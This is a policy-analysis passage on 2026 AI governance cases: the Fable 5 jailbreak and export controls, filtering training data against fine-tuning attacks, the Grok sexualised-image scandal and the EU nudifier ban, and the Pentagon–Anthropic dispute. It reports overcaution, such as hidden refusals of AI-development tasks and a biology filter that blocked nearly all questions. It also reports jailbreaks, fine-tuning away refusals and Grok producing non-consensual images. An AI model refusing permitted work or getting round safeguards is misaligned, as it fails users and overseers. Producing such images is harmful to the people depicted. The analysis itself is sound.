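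Because the institute works under voluntary agreements, it cannot order a company to fix what it finds. The American government did force a change on 12 June 2026, when it placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's filter and obtained a list of software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

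Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. During the shutdown, defenders had lost the tool along with attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026) described this dilemma at the time in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

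So a public authority can make a developer strengthen a filter within weeks, even without a law written for the purpose. But the authority's first public step was close to the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the flaw may have been minor. That judgement comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making it. The problem arose partly because there was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

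Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating, from 0 to 4, depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and said regulation should make such rules binding on all frontier developers.

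### One model in two versions

In November 2026 Anthropic again released one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cyber safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Both versions therefore have the dangerous abilities, and the protection comes from the filters and the vetting of applicants.

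This makes sense as engineering, because a request to write an exploit may be legitimate or criminal depending on who sends it, and no filter can reliably tell which from the text. Checking the customer supplies the missing information. It also lets the company running the programme decide which hospital, university or security firm gets the full model. The American government helped to develop the biology programme for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. At that version's launch, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

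Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses tiers of risk to determine when the biology safeguards have to be in place. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, dates the present level of protection to May 2025, when Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used expert red-teaming, automated tests and an exercise with PhD-level biologists to assess how much the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The model was more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that it still fell short of the next tier and kept the same safeguards. Anthropic wrote the tiers, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results.

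Anthropic also decides what else to filter. It launched Fable 5 with limits on helping people develop frontier AI models, and did not tell users when those limits applied. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the limits visible. They affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so few people would have noticed. Fable models still decline a narrow set of such tasks, including the design of specialised AI chips. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. The restriction could also slow down honest competitors, and no outside body had to approve it.

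Public criticism ended the secrecy within days. It would be less effective against a weak filter, because the people who benefit from one do not complain. Customers do complain when filters block their requests, and Anthropic presented the looser filters in Fable 5.1 partly as a response to their feedback. A company can also set its own limits on how far it yields to commercial pressure. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

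### Why the filter stays behind

All of this depends on the developer running the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, the file does not include the filter, which is a separate program. The company can publish the filter too, but whoever downloads the model chooses whether to use it. The company also has no account to close and no stored conversations to check. If someone finds a flaw, the developer cannot retrain the filter for everybody, as Anthropic did in June.

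Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard does remain in the weights when a model is published. But it is usually shallow. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on different examples, and remove the refusals without erasing the underlying knowledge. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring them.

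When one company publishes a model, it can therefore make another company's filter less useful. If an open-weight model can do everything that a Fable filter blocks, the filter does very little to protect the public, though it still protects Anthropic from blame. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that could write the disputed demonstration in the June case. For abilities that only the leading closed models have, a filter delays misuse until someone publishes a comparable model. That delay is useful if others use it to repair software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

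### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material. In the main test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material they had removed.

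The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 books, and did so better than the alternatives in every comparison but one. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an innocent user might, the filtered models' low scores on dangerous biology did not change. The same fine-tuning weakened circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing when it starts on a dangerous topic. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave stronger protection than either alone. Removing the documents did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

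This is good evidence that knowledge missing from a model is harder to restore than a trained refusal is to remove, but it doesn't show that a filtered model is safe to publish. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats and could not measure whether anyone could build a weapon. The models were small by the standards of frontier developers, and a more capable one might infer some of the information missing from its training data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right papers may therefore need only a model that interprets them well.

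Removing dangerous knowledge from training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens makes up a small part of the world's writing, and most users will not miss it. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to attack the program or to fix it, so a developer could hardly remove the data that helps attackers and keep the data that helps defenders. Removal has a drawback in biology too, because a vaccine researcher who can apply for an exemption from a filter still could not get knowledge from a model that never acquired it.

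Data filtering has the advantage of being much harder to reverse than anything Anthropic does with Fable. A new manager can switch off a misuse filter in an afternoon, but teaching a model the material left out of its training data requires substantial retraining. The developer still has to choose to leave that material out.

### The case for publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, and for most models they outweigh the risks. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model completely, which largely closes the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe for closed models. Tests like those in *Deep Ignorance* require full access to the weights. Universities, small companies and poorer countries can adapt a model that they could not afford to train. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

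Another argument for publishing models comes from June 2026, when users around the world lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of an American order concerning foreigners. They had no say in it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Someone who worries about a few companies and one or two governments controlling a technology everyone depends on has good reason to see the lack of an off switch as a protection. Security researchers have also long held that publishing a flaw responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic cites that view as a reason for not blocking all searches for flaws.

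The argument is weakest where a single success could kill very many people and defenders cannot respond quickly. A company can repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, but a population needs months or years to get a new vaccine. The sensible test is how much a model adds to what people can already do. The draft jailbreak scale starts from the same test, and scores a jailbreak 0 if it gives attackers nothing new. Publishing a model that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm. Publishing one that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon is a different decision, because nobody can reverse it. Anthropic's own assessments put Fable 5 in that class, which is a strong reason to keep its weights private.

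### Duties for hosts and users

Once a developer has given up control of a model, other companies can take on some of the developer's duties. Many people who use open-weight models rent computers from a cloud company or use a service that hosts the model for them. *Beyond Training* reviews proposals to make such companies check who their customers are, keep records, verify what runs on their machines and cut off those who break the rules. A host can also put a misuse filter in front of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning strips out the safeguards inside a model, but it need not affect a control that the host operates.

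Checking identities is much easier when a few large customers rent thousands of chips to train a model than when millions of people send short requests, many of them generated by programs. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on privacy far more than recording who rented a data centre. A law could instead put duties on companies that modify an open-weight model and sell the result, although *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to start with voluntary guidance and obligations on the original developers before regulating such companies directly.

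None of this applies to someone who runs a model on their own machine. *Beyond Training* examines 20 mechanisms and rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself. The law can still punish an individual for making malware or a weapon, as it could before AI, but usually only after the harm is done.

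## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators' response

Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, and is built into X, his social network. It runs on xAI's servers, so the company could screen every request. Yet at the end of 2025, Grok began editing photographs to undress the people in them for almost anyone who asked.

The feature launched on 29 December. Users gave Grok a picture of a stranger or a celebrity, told it to put the person in underwear or a bikini, and posted the result on X. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis by Peryton Intelligence, a firm that studies online hate, reported in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images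 in eleven days*.

### How many images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result: 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaled up, that makes

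0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million.

The same method gave an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. That is 0.5% of the total, so the estimate must be based on about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The CCDH's figure of three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not a count of victims, and it includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist. An AI tool sorted the images, although a CCDH spokesperson also described the sample as manually reviewed.

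These problems make the exact number uncertain, but it would still be very large even if the estimate were several times too high. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January.

### What xAI changed and how it defended itself

X first held users responsible, warning through its Safety account in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying customers, which, as Engadget observed, made the harmful capability a paid feature. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The company said that Grok would now reject requests for sexualised images of real people, including edits that put them in bikinis, and that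 it blocked such images where they were illegal.

SpaceX, another Musk company, has since bought xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the company's defence that it tightened its protections promptly once "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. The people who asked for the images bear responsibility, but if anything like 65% of the output was sexualised, this was one of the main uses of the tool, and users could do it by typing a plain request.

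The American states of Virginia and Oregon give a different account in lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026. They allege that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a lagging product. Virginia's complaint contrasts this with the rest of the chatbot industry, which it describes as increasingly worried about such images, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims, and a complaint is weak evidence of exactly what rival image generators blocked at the time.

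xAI's own conduct is better evidence that protection was possible. It announced a restriction on undressing real people 16 days after the launch, and only five days after trying the paywall. Nothing about this required a scientific advance, since refusal training and filters already existed. The cost to xAI is not public, but the company was evidently able to bear it by the middle of January. It could have paid the same cost before the launch.

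Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

It is less clear how well the January restrictions worked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Standard, apparently in February, that he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content.

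### The proceedings so far

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Authorities in California, Britain and the EU opened investigations, which have moved far more slowly than the company did.

California was among the quickest to respond, with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sending xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January. The office was still talking to the company a month later, and Bonta accused xAI of deflecting responsibility. "Just because you stop going forward doesn't mean you get a pass," he said of its past conduct. California does not appear to have sued or settled with xAI by early December. Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws, which let them argue, without waiting for a law on AI, that the product's design harmed the public.

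Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in the second week of January. Under the Online Safety Act it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation.

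Ofcom's online safety director explained some of the reasons for such delays in a letter to a House of Lords committee about the Act in general. Ofcom's strongest power is to seek a court order that cuts off a service's British income or blocks the service altogether. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, told the committee that Ofcom can start that process only while a breach is continuing, and that an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. A company that spreads large numbers of illegal pictures for two weeks and then stops may therefore escape the order, although Ofcom can still fine it. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order urgent interim measures.

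The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. X has filed three annual DSA risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA is a form of management-based regulation, and X's reports illustrate the main weakness of this approach, which is that a company can leave a hazard out of its plan.

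An earlier DSA case against X, about its blue check marks, took two years and ended in a €120 million fine. X has challenged the fine in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has applied to support the challenge. X and the US government could oppose a penalty over Grok in the same way.

### What made xAI change course

xAI restricted the feature before any regulator had fined it over Grok, so a fine cannot have caused the change. Publicity and the threat of legal action could each have done so, and the dates only partly distinguish between these explanations.

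The paywall of 9 January came after more than a week of public anger but before Ofcom opened its investigation. The stronger restriction of 14 January came after the investigation had opened. This timing could mean that xAI made only a token change when embarrassed and accepted a real limit once it faced legal danger, or simply that it kept giving ground as the outcry grew. xAI's decision to block images where they were illegal suggests that the law influenced the details, since a company worried only about its reputation would have less reason to vary the restriction by country.

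Apple and Google could have threatened to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and removal would have hurt the company faster than any fine. They could have made such a threat privately, so the public sequence of events is not enough to determine whether one played a part.

The fall in requests is poor evidence for any of these explanations. Requests peaked a week before xAI's first restriction, so some of the decline probably happened because users lost interest.

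### The European ban

In May 2026, after the outrage over Grok, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban such tools, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, added the ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices, and it has applied since 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It separately covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

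- The system is intended to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not installed "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The first situation covers typical "nudification" apps. The second covers general image generators such as Grok, and makes a previously optional safeguard a condition of selling them.

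The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, but only if they use it to make the forbidden material. The Act does not count purely personal, non-professional use as deployment, so a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate is dealt with mainly under criminal law.

The law does not prescribe a particular filter. Its recitals, which state the legislature's reasons, do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the rules. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists measures a provider could use, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try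 to get round them in foreseeable ways. A provider must also respond when someone reports a way past them.

This standard rises as the technology improves, so the law is not already out of date when it takes effect. It also ties each company's duty to what its competitors do. If most image generators block a kind of request, a company that allows it will find it hard to call its own protections state of the art.

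The ban's recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, so the ban does not cover an ordinary bikini edit of an adult. This is surprising because such edits made up much of the Grok craze that prompted the ban. xAI itself promised in January to reject them. Other laws on privacy, data protection and the use of a person's image may still apply.

### Enforcing it

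Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain or go to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on what the ban means remain open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

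The Commission oversees AI systems built into very large platforms, as Grok is built into X. Under the recitals, oversight starts with the platform's DSA risk assessment, but X's assessments left Grok out. The AI Office may also investigate on its own.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that, among smaller sites, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They mostly asked users to tick a box confirming that the person in the picture had consented. Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid harming anyone. None of the ten refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

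One day's defiance is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year. Proving a violation is a harder problem. The test did not prove one, because the law protects identifiable people who have not consented and the picture showed no real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process images or to have a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

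At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When a site uses an open-weight model, authorities have to act against the site or the companies it depends on. The Commission began acting against such companies on 2 December, when it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. Britain has chosen criminal law, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences aimed at the tools themselves.

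### Objections to the ban

Before the final text was agreed, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could reach too far, particularly into open-source AI. It argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final law is largely consistent with this. It requires adequate safeguards rather than perfect ones, and under the recitals, corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer released the system, including as open source. It remains unclear what counts as a "significant technical modification". If an hour of cheap fine-tuning does not count, a developer could be responsible for a model whose refusals are easy to remove.

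The ban also restricts expression, as its drafters acknowledge. They say this is justified because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. That is a narrow target, and the harm to the people depicted is serious. But the text has no general exception for satire, so an artist who wants to make a realistic nude of a president needs the president's consent. Companies may also block much more than the law requires, because wrongly refusing an artist does them little harm, while a fine could reach 7% of their turnover. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 was so cautious that it stopped nearly all biology questions.

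Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing its existing ones. It probably did for small nudification sites, because the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms. The doubt is fair in X's case. The DSA already required X to assess this risk before the images appeared in December 2025, and almost a year later the Commission had still not decided whether the company had broken the law.

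## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In the Grok case, governments wanted a company to restrict what its users could do. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead asked Anthropic to lift its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed public account of the facts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that order in August, and a month later an appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in a related case.

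### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI select and kill people without a human decision.

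In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on autonomous killing and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

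Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was accurate, the dispute was less about any planned operation than about who would decide what was allowed if the plans changed.

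### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

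Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed in March under two laws.

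The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin suspended most of them on 26 March. The government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring as a sign that the company had suffered little, but the growth came after the suspension, so it is poor evidence of what the measures would have done.

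Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports cited in the case said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

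### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered that all such contracts include the "any lawful use" clause, so OpenAI presumably accepted it, perhaps with conditions. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

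Amodei was attacking a competitor and Hegseth was bargaining, so their descriptions of the rivals' terms are weak evidence of how far OpenAI's terms differed from the ones Anthropic had refused. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a brief they signed in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Three kinds of limit

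A developer can put a limit on use in a contract, in a usage policy or in the model itself.

| Kind of limit | How it works | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The supplier can sue over a forbidden use or end the contract | Both parties, by agreement |
| Usage policy | The developer sets general rules that users accept as a condition of access | The developer; a large customer can bargain for an exemption |
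| Trained limit | The model refuses the task, whoever asks | The developer, by retraining; also anyone who has the weights and can fine-tune them |

A usage policy becomes a contractual limit when a customer agrees to it, and the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had accepted a policy containing the two prohibitions. No technical measure enforced these prohibitions. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the scores. The Pentagon could probably have broken either limit without Anthropic learning of it, unless an official or a contractor spoke up.

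A limit built into the product, by contrast, takes effect even if its users don't know about a rule. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to get past the limit.

Governments have more ways than other customers to remove a limit on use. They can make a large contract conditional on looser terms, as Hegseth did, and they may be able to compel supply by law, as he threatened to do. If a model has already been trained to refuse a use, someone would still have to retrain it to remove the refusal.

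Michael's case against Anthropic depended on confusing these kinds of limit. In a four-page memo, he warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and cloud companies test each new version before it is installed. The government then turned to a different worry, that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a future version.

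That worry has some basis, because behavioural tests cannot reliably reveal a hidden objective, as Seth and Sankarapu argue in their work on the audit gap. But the worry applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Signing the clause would not have addressed the worry, because Anthropic would still have trained the next version.

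### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin set aside the first designation and the bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. The law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the decision also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

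The second designation rests on a 2018 procurement security law with a broader definition. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

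The different definitions explain part of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But on free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government work, and lost it only when it refused the clause. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had also been in place for years without trouble. She relied heavily on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

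The order of events cannot settle this, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The memo is better evidence, and it partly supports Lin, since criticism in the press was one of the Pentagon's stated reasons. It is harder to know whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December, the Pentagon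 can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while Lin's order blocks the wider bans. The administration is divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the Pentagon was keeping the blacklist despite remarks by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Who should decide

Many people who dislike how Hegseth treated Anthropic still agree with him that a company should not decide how an army fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said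 Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

Surveillance is a difficult case for the view that limits on AI use should be left to elected government. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, purchase histories and social media posts from data brokers, then asks a model to compile a file on everyone who attended a protest in the past year. Without AI this would take thousands of analysts, and the expense has protected people's privacy where the law does not. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether the project is legal, probably in secret. Congress would not have approved the project or even considered it, so leaving the decision to elected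 government would in practice mean leaving it to the executive.

The opposing view is that company limits matter most where legislation is missing. This is persuasive in the protest case, but not in the case of a warship attacked by so many aircraft and missiles that its officers cannot approve each shot in time. Suppose tests have shown that an AI system would make fewer mistakes than the officers, and Congress has approved its use. A supplier that still forbade it would be risking the crew's lives for its own view of how to fight. The principle would also protect companies with very different values, such as one whose owners refused to let their model help defend an American ally.

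Anthropic's own reasons avoid much of this difficulty because both could stop applying. The objection to autonomous weapons would lapse once models were reliable enough, and the objection to surveillance would lapse, or at least weaken, once Congress had legislated. These reasons make a stronger case for temporary limits than for a permanent right of refusal.

Refusing to sell is also different from a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If a rival's model is nearly as good and the rival agrees to help, the Pentagon loses some time and money, but the refusal doesn't stop it or protect anyone from surveillance. A company's limit is effective only when the company has no close competitor or when its competitors set the same limit. The worry about unelected executives is also most serious in those situations.

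### When the government is the customer

Accounts of layered governance usually describe the state as the last safeguard, which steps in when companies fail. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, for example, the regulator escalates to make a firm more careful. In February the government escalated to make Anthropic less restrictive, and in June it used export controls to make the same company strengthen a filter. The two cases differ because the government was also a customer in February. A government that buys AI for its army and intelligence agencies has its own reasons to want fewer limits, and it has powers that no other customer does.

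Someone else therefore has to check how the government uses AI. The courts could do this, but the appeals court took more than six months to rule, and in April it declined to suspend the designation in the meantime. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Congress could decide that by passing a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, but the administration has opposed binding AI law.

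Without a statute, a developer that wants its limits to hold under pressure has a reason to train them into the model, where a customer cannot simply ignore them. The appeals court's ruling makes this riskier, because if shaping a model's behaviour can count as manipulating it, whatever the motive, a built-in refusal gives the Pentagon better grounds for exclusion than a contract clause does. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

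## The European AI Act: law that waits for technical standards

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and does not cover military use. The Act bans a few practices, including nudification tools, which lawmakers added after the Grok case. Most of its other rules apply either to *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, or to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but did not, largely because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

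### From legal duty to technical test

A system can count as high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose. The National Law Review's examples include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside approval under EU safety law.

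The Act's requirements are broad. The developer of a hiring tool, for instance, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it and make it appropriately accurate. An engineer cannot test whether the tool is "appropriately accurate" until she knows which mistakes to count, on what sample of applicants, and whether to count them separately for women and men.

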